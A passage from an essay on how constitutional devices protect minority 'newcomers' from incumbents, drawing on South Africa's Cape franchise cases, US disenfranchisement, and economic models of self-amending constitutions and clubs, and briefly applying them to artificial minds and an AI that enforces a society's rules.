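Suppose instead that seventy of the 90 incumbents have a concern weight of c = 0.05 and the other twenty have c = 0.5. The seventy score P at 180 − 25 = 155 and Q at 90.5, so they want to repeal the floor and adopt P. The twenty score P at 180 − 250 = −70 and Q at 95, so they want to keep the floor. If only incumbents vote, whether repeal passes depends on the majority it requires.

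| Majority required | Votes needed | Votes for repeal | The floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half | 46 | 70 | Falls |
| Two-thirds | 60 | 70 | Falls |
| Three-quarters | 68 | 70 | Falls |
| Four-fifths | 72 | 70 | Stands |

The four-fifths rule protects the newcomers only because twenty incumbents care about them. If two of the twenty changed their minds, the newcomers would lose the floor. A supermajority rule helps by reducing the number of sympathetic incumbents the newcomers need from 45 under simple majority to 19 under four-fifths, but they still depend on those incumbents' concern.

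Letting newcomers vote on the repeal helps at some thresholds. The seventy would fall short if repeal required three-quarters of all 100 members, or 75 votes, but would win if it required two-thirds, or 67.

### Four ways to entrench a protection

A supermajority requirement is the weakest of the common devices. An amendment to the United States constitution normally needs two-thirds of each house of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so any 13 of the 50 states can block it. The rule doesn't protect a group that can't find allies in 13 states.

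A protected group doesn't need allies if its protection can't be removed without its consent. Under Article V of the US constitution, which sets out the amendment procedure, no state may lose its equal vote in the Senate unless it agrees. Wyoming has fewer than 600,000 people and California has about 39 million, but each has two senators. The other 49 states together can't lawfully take that equality away from Wyoming. In the running example, the newcomers would only have to refuse to give up the floor. Newcomers who couldn't understand the question would need a guardian to refuse for them.

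An unamendable clause protects a group that can neither find allies nor give consent. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law rules out amendments that affect the country's division into states, the states' part in making laws, or the principles of Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The drafters had in mind the events of 1933, when the German parliament gave Hitler's cabinet the power to make laws that departed from the constitution. Parliament did so by the two-thirds majority the constitution required, though the Communist deputies were under arrest or in hiding.

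Even an unamendable clause depends on the judges who interpret it. In 1970 Germany's Constitutional Court upheld, by five votes to three, an amendment that let the state intercept letters and telephone calls without giving the targets access to the courts. The three dissenters thought the amendment violated Article 79(3), which puts certain constitutional principles beyond amendment. Article 79(3) does not entrench the duty to protect animals, because that duty is in Article 20a, which the clause does not cover.

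An unamendable rule also preserves its authors' mistakes. Read strictly, the newcomers' floor blocks a hugely beneficial policy if it causes even a trivial loss. Incumbents with no lawful way to correct this might start to ignore the floor, and might then do so when P came up too.

All three devices can be bypassed if the amendment rule is itself easy to change. Suppose repealing the floor takes four-fifths of the incumbents, but an ordinary law sets that requirement. The seventy can repeal that law by simple majority, then repeal the floor the same way. To prevent this, the drafters have to entrench the amendment rule as well as the right, which lawyers call double entrenchment.

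Read literally, Article V protects each state's equal vote in the Senate but not the sentence that provides this protection. Congress and 38 states could therefore delete that sentence and then reapportion the Senate by a further amendment. Some scholars think this would be lawful. Others reply that deleting the guarantee is already part of taking away the equal vote, so it needs every affected state's consent. No court has had to decide the question. Congress and the states could also leave each state its two senators but remove the Senate's powers by amendment.

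Article 79(3) does not list itself among the things it shields from amendment. Most German constitutional lawyers read it as protecting itself, since it would otherwise be almost pointless. That reading is sensible, but it makes the protection depend on judges' willingness to infer what the text does not state.

### Whether a rule can authorise its own replacement

Using an amendment rule to change the amendment rule raises a puzzle in logic. The Danish legal philosopher Alf Ross, in *On Law and Justice* (1958), doubted that a rule could authorise its own replacement at all. Suppose the incumbents use a four-fifths rule to adopt a simple-majority rule. The argument for the new rule's validity goes like this:

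1. A change to the constitution is valid only if four-fifths vote for it.
2. Four-fifths have voted that a simple majority is enough.
3. So a change to the constitution is valid if a simple majority votes for it.

The conclusion contradicts the first premise, although its authority depends on that premise. Ross also thought that a rule that refers to itself has no definite meaning.

The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied in *Self-Referring Laws* (1964) that the two rules don't contradict each other because they never apply to the same vote. The four-fifths rule holds until the incumbents replace it, and the simple-majority rule holds afterwards. Ross returned to the problem in 1969 and proposed that an unwritten rule, which nobody can amend, lies behind the written ones. It requires people to obey the authority that the amendment clause sets up until that authority names a successor,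 then to obey the successor, and so on.

The American philosopher Peter Suber argued instead in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment* (1990) that the contradiction was real but harmless, because legislatures do amend their amendment clauses and people accept the results. On his account, legal validity comes from this acceptance and need not be deduced from earlier rules. Suber also invented Nomic, a game in which each move is a proposal to change the rules. Some rules start out immutable, but the players can make them mutable by unanimous vote and then change them like any other.

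Newcomers can't take much comfort from any of these answers. If Ross's original doubt had been right, a four-fifths rule could never lawfully become a simple-majority rule, and double entrenchment would be automatic. But his later solution lets the existing authority transfer its power to a weaker one. On Hart's and Suber's accounts, incumbents can replace any amendment rule unless another accepted rule forbids it.

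Hart also distinguished two ways in which a legislature might be supreme. It might be free at every moment to make any law, in which case it can never bind its successors. Or it might also be free to limit itself, in which case it can permanently give up part of its freedom. Which kind a country has depends on what its judges and officials accept, not on logic. South Africa's judges had to choose between the two in the 1950s.

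### The Cape franchise from 1909 to 1936

From 1853 the Cape Colony let men of any race vote if they met a property qualification, and it later added a literacy requirement. The three colonies that joined it to form the Union of South Africa in 1910 gave the vote almost entirely to white men. The South Africa Act of 1909, a British statute that served as the new country's constitution, left each colony's voting rules in place. Section 35 allowed the new parliament to disqualify Cape voters on the basis of race only if both houses sat together and two-thirds of all their members agreed. Section 152 required the same majority for any change to section 35 or to section 152 itself, which closed the gap that Article V leaves open.

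The two-thirds rule protected no voters outside the Cape. When the British House of Commons debated the bill, a member proposed extending the rule to Natal's few non-white voters. According to Hansard (1909), Colonel Seely, a junior colonial minister, answered that there were only about 200 of them, so nobody would gain any real advantage by taking their votes away. His answer helps to explain why small groups often go without entrenched protection. Protection seems unnecessary until a group has enough votes to matter, and by then other people have a reason to refuse it.

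The Cape's Black voters were the first to lose their place on the common roll, and the government followed the rules exactly. The two largest white parties had merged in 1934, which left hardly any opposition on this question. In 1936 a joint sitting of Parliament passed the Representation of Natives Act by 169 votes to 11, removing about 11,000 Black voters from the roll.

In exchange, Black voters in the Cape could elect three white members of the lower house from a separate roll. Black people throughout the country could indirectly elect four white senators, and they received an advisory body, the Natives Representative Council. Its members included six white officials and sixteen Africans, twelve of them elected and four nominated by the government. The council could discuss and report on bills that affected Africans, but neither the government nor parliament had to take its advice. In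 August 1946, after police had violently put down a strike by African mineworkers, the councillors adjourned in protest and called on the government to abolish all discriminatory laws. The National Party, which won power in 1948 on a programme of apartheid, abolished the council in 1951. The Cape's Black voters lost their three representatives in the lower house in 1960.

Black voters in the Cape therefore had their entrenched vote replaced, through no choice of their own, with a smaller vote and a consultative voice, and 24 years later they had neither. A group that is offered such an exchange should ask whether the replacement has the same protection as the right it gives up.

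### The Harris judgments

The National Party next moved against the Cape's Coloured voters, who could swing several seats to the opposition United Party. "Coloured" was the official term for people of mixed ancestry. In 1951 the government passed the Separate Representation of Voters Act, which moved these voters to a separate roll. The government didn't have two-thirds of a joint sitting, so it passed the Act through each house separately, by simple majority.

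The government had some legal authority for this short cut. In 1931 a British statute had freed South Africa's parliament to repeal British laws, including the South Africa Act. In 1937 the country's highest court, the Appellate Division, had rejected a Black voter's challenge to the 1936 Act and ruled that judges couldn't question the procedure a sovereign parliament used to make laws.

Four Coloured voters challenged the 1951 Act, and on 20 March 1952 all five judges of the Appellate Division found it invalid. Horrell reports in *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa*, a yearly record of events, that the judges accepted that parliament was sovereign but held that, on entrenched matters, it was sovereign only when acting in a joint sitting with a two-thirds majority. They overruled the 1937 decision, which the court had reached without hearing argument on the main point.

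This reasoning partly avoids Hart's choice between two kinds of supremacy. Parliament could still make any law it liked, so it had lost none of its power. But the South Africa Act defined "parliament" partly by procedure, so two houses voting separately were not parliament for this purpose, any more than an informal gathering of members would be.

The prime minister, D. F. Malan, refused to accept the judgment. His government passed an Act that made all members of both houses a High Court of Parliament, which could overrule the Appellate Division by simple majority. The opposition boycotted the new court, and in August 1952 the government's members sat as its judges and restored the law they had passed.

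The ordinary courts struck this Act down too, and in November the Appellate Division unanimously agreed. It held that a right guaranteed by the constitution implied access to a court that could enforce it, and that the new court was merely parliament under another name. McWhinney found in *Court Versus Legislature in the Union of South Africa* that the five judges wrote separate opinions but all assumed that courts could strike down a law on Cape voters that parliament had not passed in the required way.

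Malan's government gave in but still insisted that the judges were wrong. Coloured voters took part in the 1953 election on the common roll, and the National Party still won more seats. In September Malan put his bill to a proper joint sitting, where it fell 16 votes short, according to *Cape Voting Bill*, a report in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. Double entrenchment and independent judges had so far held off a determined majority for two years.

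### The enlarged Senate and the Collins judgment

Malan's successor, J. G. Strijdom, tried to get the two-thirds majority without winning over opponents. In 1955 his government passed two laws by ordinary majorities. One raised the number of judges who heard cases about the validity of Acts of Parliament from five to eleven. The other enlarged the Senate from 48 to 89 members and let the largest party in each province's electoral college choose all of that province's senators. Previously, parties had shared these seats in proportion to their votes.

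*A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa* (Horrell, 1955) reports that the National Party held 94 of the 159 seats in the lower house that year. The new Senate added 77 government supporters.

| Joint sitting | Total members | Two-thirds | Votes for the government |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 1953 | 207 | 138 | 122 |
| After the Senate Act | 248 | 166 | 171 |

In February 1956 the enlarged parliament met in joint session. *Mixed-Blood Voters* (The Press, 1956) reports that the leader of the small Labour Party called it "a packed Parliament and a fraud", refused to withdraw the remark and walked out with his members. The government had the votes it needed, and the joint sitting validated the 1951 law and removed the Cape franchise from the list of entrenched matters.

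The United Party brought a last challenge in the names of two Coloured voters, including W. D. Collins. The Appellate Division ruled for the government by ten votes to one in November 1956 (the case appears in the 1957 law reports). Horrell's *A Survey of Race Relations in South Africa* for 1955–56 summarises both sides. The chief justice considered the two laws separately. The Senate Act did not affect anyone's right to vote, and the South Africa Act allowed parliament to reconstitute the Senate. The second law did take away voting rights, but it had the two-thirds majority it needed. He concluded that the result was lawful because each step was lawful.

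Oliver Schreiner, the only dissenter, looked at the plan as a whole. Nobody seriously disputed that the government had created the new Senate solely to obtain a two-thirds majority in one particular joint sitting. Schreiner held that a Senate created for that purpose was not a house of parliament in the sense that section 152 required.

Schreiner's argument extends the logic of 1952. If judges could refuse to recognise parliament when its members sat as a court, they could also refuse to recognise a Senate that existed only to produce a majority. One objection, which seems weak in a case this blatant, is that governments often change electoral rules to suit themselves, so judges who examine their motives may find few legislatures they can recognise. India's Supreme Court accepted a comparable limit in 1973, when it held by seven votes to six that parliament could not use its amending power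 to destroy the constitution's basic structure.

The government moved some 50,000 Coloured voters to a separate roll, according to the South African Institute of Race Relations. From 1958 these voters elected four white members of the lower house, but they lost this representation in 1970. The government also gave them an advisory council, which the South African Coloured People's Organization called a "stooge council" before it first met.

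### Which step defeated the protection

The enlarged court attracted much criticism. The new judges increased the majority but probably didn't change the outcome. A full bench of the Cape court had already unanimously rejected the voters' challenge, and Chief Justice Albert Centlivres, who had written the 1952 judgment against the government, also upheld the scheme.

The protection failed because parliament could change the Senate by ordinary vote. Section 152 protected the franchise and the rule for amending it, but not the membership of the body whose two-thirds majority the rule required, so the government could choose who counted toward that majority.

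The seventy incumbents in the running example could do the same. They are two votes short of four-fifths, but if a simple majority can admit new voting members, they can admit ten people who agree with them and have 80 votes out of 100. They could still do this under a two-thirds rule for admissions. A floor with double entrenchment is therefore secure only if the rules on who votes are at least as hard to change as the floor.

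A requirement that the Coloured voters themselves consent would have survived the new Senate, because extra senators could not have given that consent. But a government that controls the register of a protected group can, over time, change the membership until it finds people who will consent, and a hostile government might have tried this. South African officials were already deciding who counted as Coloured. Horrell reports that by May 1956 they had dealt with 18,469 cases in which somebody objected to the group a person claimed, and had classified 1,182 of these people as white, 9,642 as Coloured and 7,645 as African.

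Few people defended the enlarged Senate for its own sake. A columnist for the pro-government newspaper *Die Burger*, quoted in a 1959 article that South African History Online reproduces, called it "abnormal machinery necessitated by an abnormal situation." In 1960 parliament made the Senate smaller again and restored proportional election, but it did not restore the Cape franchise.

### Voting rights in the American South after Reconstruction

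Unlike South Africa's government, which changed the text and then obeyed it, white politicians in the American South made a constitutional protection useless without changing its text. After the Civil War, the Fifteenth Amendment (1870) forbade the states to deny anyone the vote because of race. Article V made the amendment as hard to repeal as any other part of the constitution, and it has never been repealed. During Reconstruction, while federal troops and prosecutors enforced the new rules, Black men voted in large numbers and held seats in Congress and in state legislatures.

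Armed groups used murder, threats and fraud to suppress Black men's votes in the 1870s, and federal enforcement weakened. White politicians who had won power this way then changed the voting rules. Starting with Mississippi in 1890, Southern states adopted poll taxes and literacy tests, which officials applied much more strictly to Black applicants. Louisiana's constitution of 1898 excused men from its tests if they or their fathers or grandfathers had been able to vote before 1867, when almost no Black people could. The state had about 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and about 5,000 in 1900.

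None of these rules mentioned race, and the Supreme Court let them stand. In *Williams v. Mississippi* (1898), it found that their wording did not discriminate. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), a Black man from Alabama claimed that the state's whole voter registration system was a fraud on the constitution. The majority answered that if he was right, it would make no sense to add his name to a fraudulent register. It also said that relief from a political wrong on this scale had to come from the state's people or the political branches of the federal government. Congress had repealed most of its voting rights enforcement laws in 1894, and large-scale enforcement resumed only with the Voting Rights Act of 1965.

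Black people were a majority of Mississippi's population in 1890, but that didn't protect their votes either. They lost them because election officials wanted to disenfranchise them and because Congress and the courts would not intervene. An entrenched right can therefore fail without any amendment. Of the four devices, only the consent of people able to resist would have made much difference.

### Why votes might outlast rights

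The South's disenfranchisement also counts against the common belief that votes are more durable than rights. In *Rights and Votes*, Levinson observes that designers of constitutions and companies usually make this assumption. Madison dismissed lists of rights as "parchment barriers" but trusted the structure of government to hold. White Southerners before the Civil War thought a veto in the Senate would protect slavery better than any right to property. The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson rely partly on the same assumption to explain the spread of democracy. In their account, elites who fear revolution give poor people the vote because a promise to share wealth would be too easy to break.

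Levinson found that nobody had explained why votes should be harder to take away than promised welfare payments. If the elite could stop the payments, it could presumably also abolish elections. He notes that Black Southerners seem to have lost their votes and their rights with equal ease.

Levinson (2011) tries to supply the missing explanation in an earlier article, *Parchment and Politics*. He begins with Thomas Hobbes's view that a ruler able to repeal the laws could not be bound by them, then collects several reasons why powerful people nonetheless keep rules they dislike. They may prefer a bad settlement to a fight over a new one. They may expect to lose power one day and want their rivals to follow the rules then. Parties, lobbyists and officials build their careers around existing institutions and would lose this investment if those institutions were replaced. People also grow so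 used to an arrangement that they stop thinking of it as a choice.

A further mechanism is political feedback, in which a rule creates its own supporters. Tax relief on mortgages, for example, creates homeowners who defend it. Similarly, people who have the vote won't use it to disenfranchise themselves, and the politicians they elect don't want to lose their votes.

The reasons so far apply to policies as well as procedures, but Levinson suggests two advantages of procedures. Their effects are less certain, because nobody knows all the decisions a legislature will make, so a party that loses today can hope to win later. Procedures also bundle many decisions together. Levinson's example is a divided university department that could never agree on a single appointment but accepts an appointments committee. Each faction puts up with some colleagues it didn't want because the committee will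 also appoint some it did want, and because scrapping the committee would mean fighting over every post. He presents this account as plausible rather than proven, and adds that people could get some of the same stability by agreeing on a package of policies.

This explains quite well why legislatures and elections last, but it is less convincing about one group's place in them. Replacing parliament would have had unpredictable effects on the National Party, but removing Coloured voters from the roll had predictable ones, since everybody knew which party they supported. Political feedback also worked in both directions, because their votes gave the United Party a reason to defend their place on the roll and the National Party a reason to remove them. And the hope of alternating in power reassures large parties more than it reassures a group that will always be a tenth of the population.

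Bundling could protect newcomers by tying their protection to something the incumbents want for themselves. Section 152 of the South Africa Act did this by accident. It protected both the Cape franchise and the equality of English and Afrikaans, the language of most National Party voters. But parliament could amend the entrenched matters one at a time, and in 1956 it ended the franchise's entrenchment while keeping the languages entrenched. A bundle would protect newcomers only if the incumbents had to keep or reject all of it.

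Josh Chafetz, in a reply to Levinson, thinks this account leaves out morality. He argues that people may obey a constitution partly because they feel obliged to accept the community's decisions even when they disagree. The events of 1952 fit both explanations. Malan's government controlled the police and the army and thought the judges were wrong, yet it obeyed. It may have respected the law or feared that judges would invalidate the coming election. Its later conduct suggests that it respected legal form but cared very little about what the form was meant to protect. That was enough to delay the disenfranchisement by about four years.

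### How long constitutions last

Every device described so far also depends on the survival of the constitution that contains it. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates that around 7% of national constitutions written since 1789 don't last two years, half are gone after about 19 years, and only about a fifth reach 50. Thomas Jefferson, who wanted each generation to write its own constitution, had calculated from mortality tables that one should expire after 19 years, which is close to the estimated median.

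Drafters of a new constitution often copy the old one's protections. But replacing a constitution gives incumbents a chance to reopen everything, including clauses that nobody could lawfully amend. Under Article 146, for example, Germany's Basic Law will lapse when a constitution freely adopted by the German people takes effect. Lawyers disagree about whether the new constitution would have to respect the principles that Article 79(3) protects from amendment.

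The United States replaced its first constitution by breaking that constitution's amendment rule. The Articles of Confederation required every state legislature to agree to any change. The convention of 1787 declared that its new constitution would take effect once nine of the thirteen states had ratified it, and it did. According to Law & Liberty's *Sanford Levinson's New Constitutional Settlement*, the constitutional lawyer Sanford Levinson (not the Levinson of *Rights and Votes*) has cited this as a precedent for replacing the present constitution. Under his proposal, randomly chosen citizens would draft the changes and a national referendum would approve them, which would bypass the small states' power to keep their equal votes in the Senate.

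Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton also find that constitutions tend to last longer when they are reasonably easy to amend, fairly detailed, and made with the participation of many groups. The first finding is a problem for anyone who wants to protect newcomers by making a constitution rigid, because incumbents who can't change a rule that seriously frustrates them have more reason to discard the whole constitution. Drafters might do better to entrench a short list of protections against severe harm and leave most other rules open to ordinary amendment. The seventy incumbents would still want P, but they could get most other things they wanted without a new constitution.

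## Models of groups that choose their own future rules

A change to a constitution can also change who decides on the next change. South Africa's government exploited this when it enlarged the Senate. People may also reject a change they would otherwise like because they expect others to use the new rules against them. Economists' models of such choices help to explain when incumbents would admit newcomers, expel them or leave the rules alone.

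### States that settle who decides next

*Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2008) models a society that is always in one of a limited number of states. Each state determines what every member receives per period and which groups, called winning coalitions, can move the society to another state. Under majority rule, any majority is a winning coalition, and under a dictatorship, any group that includes the dictator is one. Any two winning coalitions in the same state share at least one member.

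The members look ahead, and they value a payoff one period later at β times the same payoff now, where the discount factor β lies between 0 and 1. Nobody can make a binding promise, so people who gain power through a reform can't commit to not using it against those who granted it.

Their first example has an elite and a middle class. Under absolutism the elite alone decides what happens next. Under a constitutional monarchy the middle class feels secure enough to invest, which raises tax revenue, so the elite is better off too. But the middle class now makes the decisions, and it prefers democracy, which ends the elite's privileges. The payoffs below are invented to fit this story.

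| | Absolutism | Constitutional monarchy | Democracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite's payoff per period | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Middle class's payoff per period | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Who decides what comes next | Elite | Middle class | Middle class |

If the elite grants a constitution, it gets 3 for one period and 1 in every later period. If it refuses, it gets 2 for ever. Reform is better for the elite when

3 + β/(1 − β) > 2/(1 − β)

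which simplifies to β < 0.5. An impatient elite therefore grants the constitution and a patient one refuses. At β = 0.9, reform is worth 12 to the elite and refusal is worth 20. A constitutional monarchy that lasted would be worth 30 and would triple the middle class's income, but the middle class can't promise to stop there.

### Why incumbents might refuse to admit anyone

The same numbers can be applied to admitting a new group. Suppose the incumbents are the elite and the newcomers are artificial minds with no standing. For simplicity, suppose also that the two groups are equal in size and that each can be treated as a single person. Granting the newcomers some standing would make them cooperate more willingly, and both groups would gain, but the newcomers could then use their position to take control. Incumbents with β above 0.5 would refuse them any standing, even though the incumbents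 would gain from this first step and may bear the newcomers no ill will.

Incumbents in the running example chose P because it benefited them. Here they turn down something that would benefit them. Persuading them that newcomers are useful won't help, because they already know it.

A limit on the newcomers' later powers might help, such as a cap on their share of the votes. If the cap were certain to hold, the middle arrangement would give incumbents 3 in every period, and they would agree to it at any β. But suppose that after each period there is a chance f that the cap fails and the newcomers take over. Incumbents will then admit them only if

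f < (1 − β)/β

The limit must be more reliable when incumbents look further ahead. Its chance of failure per period has to be below about 11% at β = 0.9 and below about 1% at β = 0.99.

Incumbents' concern for the newcomers can take the place of a limit. With concern weight c, incumbents value exclusion at 2 + c and newcomer control at 1 + 4c. When c is above a third, even very patient incumbents prefer newcomer control to exclusion.

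Newcomers also need a commitment from incumbents. In the elite's case, the middle class invests because it feels secure deciding what comes next, but the elite fears that same power. If incumbents kept the power to restore exclusion, the newcomers might hold back their cooperation. If incumbents could seize what the newcomers had built and receive 5 for one period and 2 in each later period, they would do so when β was below two-thirds. More patient incumbents would leave the newcomers alone because they would lose too much future cooperation. Patience therefore makes incumbents less inclined to betray newcomers, even though it also makes them more afraid of newcomers.

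If neither group could leave the middle arrangement without the other's consent, incumbents would block a takeover and newcomers would block a return to exclusion. A cap on newcomers' votes protects only the incumbents, and an entrenched right protects only the newcomers, so each may be hard to get without the other.

### Why some arrangements last

Acemoglu and colleagues prove that when people are patient enough and their preferences contain no cycles, one can work out step by step which states are stable. A state is stable unless some winning coalition in it prefers another stable state.

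1. Democracy is stable, because the middle class decides and likes democracy best.
2. Constitutional monarchy is not stable, because the middle class decides there too and prefers democracy, which would last.
3. Absolutism is stable. The elite would rather have a constitutional monarchy, but that wouldn't last, and the elite likes democracy less than absolutism.

So people with the power to change an arrangement can end up keeping it even though they would prefer another, because the one they prefer would not last. This can keep newcomers out, as in the admission example, but it can also preserve newcomers' protections that incumbents dislike, if repeal would lead to further changes that the incumbents would like even less.

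A second general result is that a stable state can be worse for everyone than another state. Absolutism gives the elite 2 and the middle class 1, when each could have 3. Patience makes this bad outcome more likely, although economists usually expect it to help people cooperate. The same reasoning could explain why a company's directors turn down a chief executive who would raise its value. They may expect the executive to become powerful enough to take away their privileges.

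The order of votes and the choice of who makes proposals have little effect on which states are stable. A right to put motions to the incumbents would therefore not give newcomers a secure position in this model. Consultative voice would not either, but the model is a poor test of it because everyone already knows everyone else's payoffs.

In the 2012 version of their paper, the three economists also discuss clauses that require unanimous consent. If nobody could end the constitutional monarchy without the elite's agreement, the elite would adopt it and both sides would be better off. But such a clause isn't credible when a supermajority has the actual power to override it, as the American convention did in 1787. An elite that expects an override will refuse the reform, however well the clause is drafted.

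### Clubs that vote on their members

Kevin Roberts, an Oxford economist, developed an earlier model in which the only rule a group chooses is who belongs to it. In *Dynamic voting in clubs* (2015, first circulated in 1999), Roberts assumes that people join a club in a fixed order and leave in reverse order. In each period the members vote by majority on the club's next size, and whoever belongs after the vote can vote in the next period. People further down the order prefer a larger club. Roberts proves that the median member's choice wins and that the club then grows or shrinks, without reversing, until its size stops changing.

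A club may stop at a size that its median member doesn't want. In a version of one of Roberts's examples, the median member of a club of 13 would prefer a club of 12, but a club of 12 would then shrink to 10. This member's loss in each period is the square of the difference between the club's size and 12. Staying at 13 gives a loss of 1 in every period, while shrinking gives no loss in the first period and a loss of 4 in every later period. The club therefore stays at 13 if the discount factor β is at least a quarter.

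When members share the cost of something they all use, the median member always wants the club to grow. Roberts suggests the European Union as a possible example. If such a club stops growing before it has admitted everyone, it is always because of what the next members would vote for once admitted. The median member would welcome them if they could promise to admit nobody else.

In other clubs, members divide something among themselves, so each would prefer a smaller club as long as they could stay in it. This is closer to the threat newcomers face. Suppose such a club has the 90 incumbents and, at the end of the order, the 10 newcomers. It needs at least 50 members to function, losing membership is very harmful, and everyone is patient.

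A club of between 51 and 99 members would shrink to 50, because the 50 most senior members are a majority and know they are safe. In a club of 100, they are only half, and the rest are 40 other incumbents and 10 newcomers. The 40 would prefer a club without the newcomers, but once the newcomers had gone, the 50 seniors would be a majority and could expel the 40 too. The 40 therefore vote with the newcomers, and the club stays at 100.

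A stricter rule can destroy this protection. Suppose that expelling anyone takes two-thirds of the votes. A club of 76 is now stable, because expelling its 26 most junior members would take 51 votes and only the 50 who remained would be safe afterwards. In the club of 100, expulsion takes 67 votes, so the 76 most senior members can expel the other 24, including every newcomer, without fear of being next. The supermajority rule makes more of the incumbents secure, so they no longer have a reason to defend the newcomers.

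All this depends on the fixed order, which makes the junior incumbents next in line for expulsion. If incumbents could expel the newcomers under a rule that would never apply to incumbents, the 40 would have nothing to fear from doing so. Humans who exclude animals are in that position. Artificial minds might find better allies than animals do, since a rule against one kind of digital person could perhaps apply later to humans who had uploaded their minds.

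*Voting for voters* (Barberà, Maschler and Shalev, 1998) studies societies that can't expel anyone. One member's vote is enough to admit a candidate, and the society lasts for a known number of periods. In the simplest version, members regard everybody else as either a friend or an enemy. They gain one unit for each period they spend with a friend and lose slightly more than one for each period with an enemy.

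Suppose a lone founder has three friends and four enemies among the candidates, in a society that will last ten periods, and that as soon as there are two or more members, they admit everyone. If the founder admits the friends immediately, they are worth 30 units over the ten periods, but the enemies arrive one period later and take away a little over 36. If the founder waits until the last period, the friends are worth only 3, but nobody has time to admit the enemies, so the founder waits. With four friends and three enemies, the founder would admit the friends at once and end up with about 13.

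Barberà and colleagues also find cases in which members do best by voting for an enemy, because everyone they admit affects later elections. These complications disappear when every friend of a friend is also a friend. Founders can then safely admit all their friends at the start.

Incumbents may thus reject newcomers they like because they distrust the people those newcomers would later admit. A ban on expulsion makes admission riskier, since incumbents cannot undo a mistake. Standing that incumbents cannot withdraw is worth more to newcomers, but incumbents may be less willing to grant it.

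### Voting rules that a group would keep

Admission also affects how many votes the group requires for a decision. In *Choosing How to Choose* (2000; final version 2004), Barbera and Jackson ask which voting rules a group with fixed membership would keep. They describe a constitution as a pair of numbers (s, S). An ordinary proposal for change passes with at least s votes, and a proposal to replace s passes with at least S. The constitution is self-stable if, for every alternative to s, fewer than S members prefer the alternative. If a group uses the same rule for both kinds of proposal, S equals s.

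Members choose between rules before they know which proposals will come up. Each member has some probability of favouring change in each vote, independently of the others, and wants the group's decisions to match their wishes as often as possible.

In one example, four cautious members each favour change 1% of the time and six reformers each favour it 99% of the time. The reformers' ideal rule is s = 4. If exactly three people wanted a change, they would almost certainly all be reformers, but any given reformer would have slightly less than an even chance of being among them. With exactly four supporters, that chance rises to nearly two-thirds. A reformer therefore wants a change to pass with four votes but not with three. By similar reasoning, the cautious members prefer s = 8.

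If the group uses one rule for everything and starts with majority rule, which requires six votes, the six reformers can lower the requirement to four. But that gives the four cautious members enough votes to raise it to eight, and the reformers are then too few to lower it again. The only self-stable rules are those requiring seven or eight votes. The reformers would have done better to stop at five, which the cautious members couldn't have raised. They don't stop there in this model because members compare each new rule only with the present one, not with the rules it might lead to.

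If everyone is equally likely to favour change, majority rule is self-stable, however cautious or reform-minded the members are. A group with two types of member always has at least one self-stable rule, but a group with three types may have none. Barbera and Jackson give an example with five members, three of whom favour change half the time, one three-eighths of the time and one three-sixteenths. The first three would ideally require two votes for change, the fourth three votes and the fifth four. When two votes are enough, the last two members raise the requirement to three. The first three members then lower it back to two, so the group can alternate between the two rules indefinitely.

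A separate amendment rule solves this problem if it is strict enough. Majority rule for ordinary decisions is self-stable in every group if changing that rule requires unanimity. If changing it requires only two-thirds, it is sometimes not self-stable. For example, in a group of 5 cautious members and 11 reformers, all 11 reformers want to make ordinary change easier, and they have more than two-thirds of the 16 votes, so they can change the rule.

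California's rule on school bonds lacked double entrenchment. Until 2000, these bonds needed two-thirds of the vote, but a ballot proposition could change that requirement with a simple majority. That year, Proposition 39 lowered it to 55%. The proposition passed with 53.4% of the vote, less than either the old or the new requirement.

A self-stable constitution need not be good for newcomers. Barbera and Jackson consider how long procedures last but not what a majority may do with them, and everyone in their model already has an equal vote. Admitting a newcomer can also make a stable rule unstable. For example, nine members who all strongly favour change may be content with majority rule, which requires five votes. If they admit a very cautious tenth member, a majority becomes six. The original nine would rather keep the requirement at five, and the newcomer could stop them only if amendments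 required unanimity.

Gafni (2025), in *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions*, drops the assumption that rules treat every member alike. In one central case, each member is equally likely to be for or against any proposal, and members who are indifferent between two rules may vote either way. This case also assumes that extra support never defeats a proposal and that a unanimous group gets its way. Under these assumptions, dictatorship is the only rule sure to survive. Under any other rule, some group with the power to change it can find a replacement that leaves none of the group's own members worse off, and the replacement passes if the indifferent members vote for it.

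The result is less bleak if indifferent members always vote to keep the existing rule. Gafni shows that some other unequal arrangements then survive whatever members expect to vote on, including one in which a single member has a veto but needs another member's support to pass anything. In computer calculations for groups of four and five, some additional rules also became stable once members considered what a change would lead to, including some that were better for the members overall. Still, equal treatment in Barbera and Jackson's model, much like the fixed order in Roberts's, prevents members from writing a rule against one particular group, which is what newcomers have most reason to fear.

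### What an AI would change

Gafni is mainly interested in organisations that run on smart contracts, which are programs that carry out a vote's result automatically. An AI that enforced a society's rules would take this much further. The largest change would be that people could bind themselves, which they can't do in these models, because the AI could keep a limit in force after one side came to regret it. The chance f that a cap on newcomers' power fails could become very small, and a unanimity clause would be credible because no supermajority could override it by force. Incumbents could then admit newcomers with less fear, and newcomers could rely on what they had received.

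But this works only if neither side can alter or replace the AI. Under CEV, any group large enough to rewrite the initial dynamic is a winning coalition. If such a group decided to remove newcomers, the AI would carry out that decision as reliably as it had the decision to admit them.

It would also remove some obstacles to doing so. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that every change of state imposes a small loss on everyone, partly to rule out endless cycles. In human societies this loss can be large, because excluded people may strike, emigrate or fight. A sufficiently capable AI could prevent it, as in Cederborg's case of the hostile 51%.

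Better prediction would bring real decisions closer to the models, which assume that people know one another's payoffs. Incumbents would learn which of their fears about newcomers were groundless and which members they could expel without being expelled next themselves. If extrapolated people cared more about the distant future than people do now, β would rise. In the admission example, incumbents with β = 0.999 would insist on a cap with less than about a 0.1% chance of failing in any period.

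An AI might also weaken one of the usual reasons for sharing power, which is that other people know things the incumbents don't. In Gafni's extension on widening and narrowing the right to vote, the group that keeps power tends to be larger when good decisions depend on pooling many people's judgement, and smaller when its members gain mostly from existing resources and when each of them is already good at judging what to do. Incumbents who could get the right decision from an AI would have little need for newcomers' advice.

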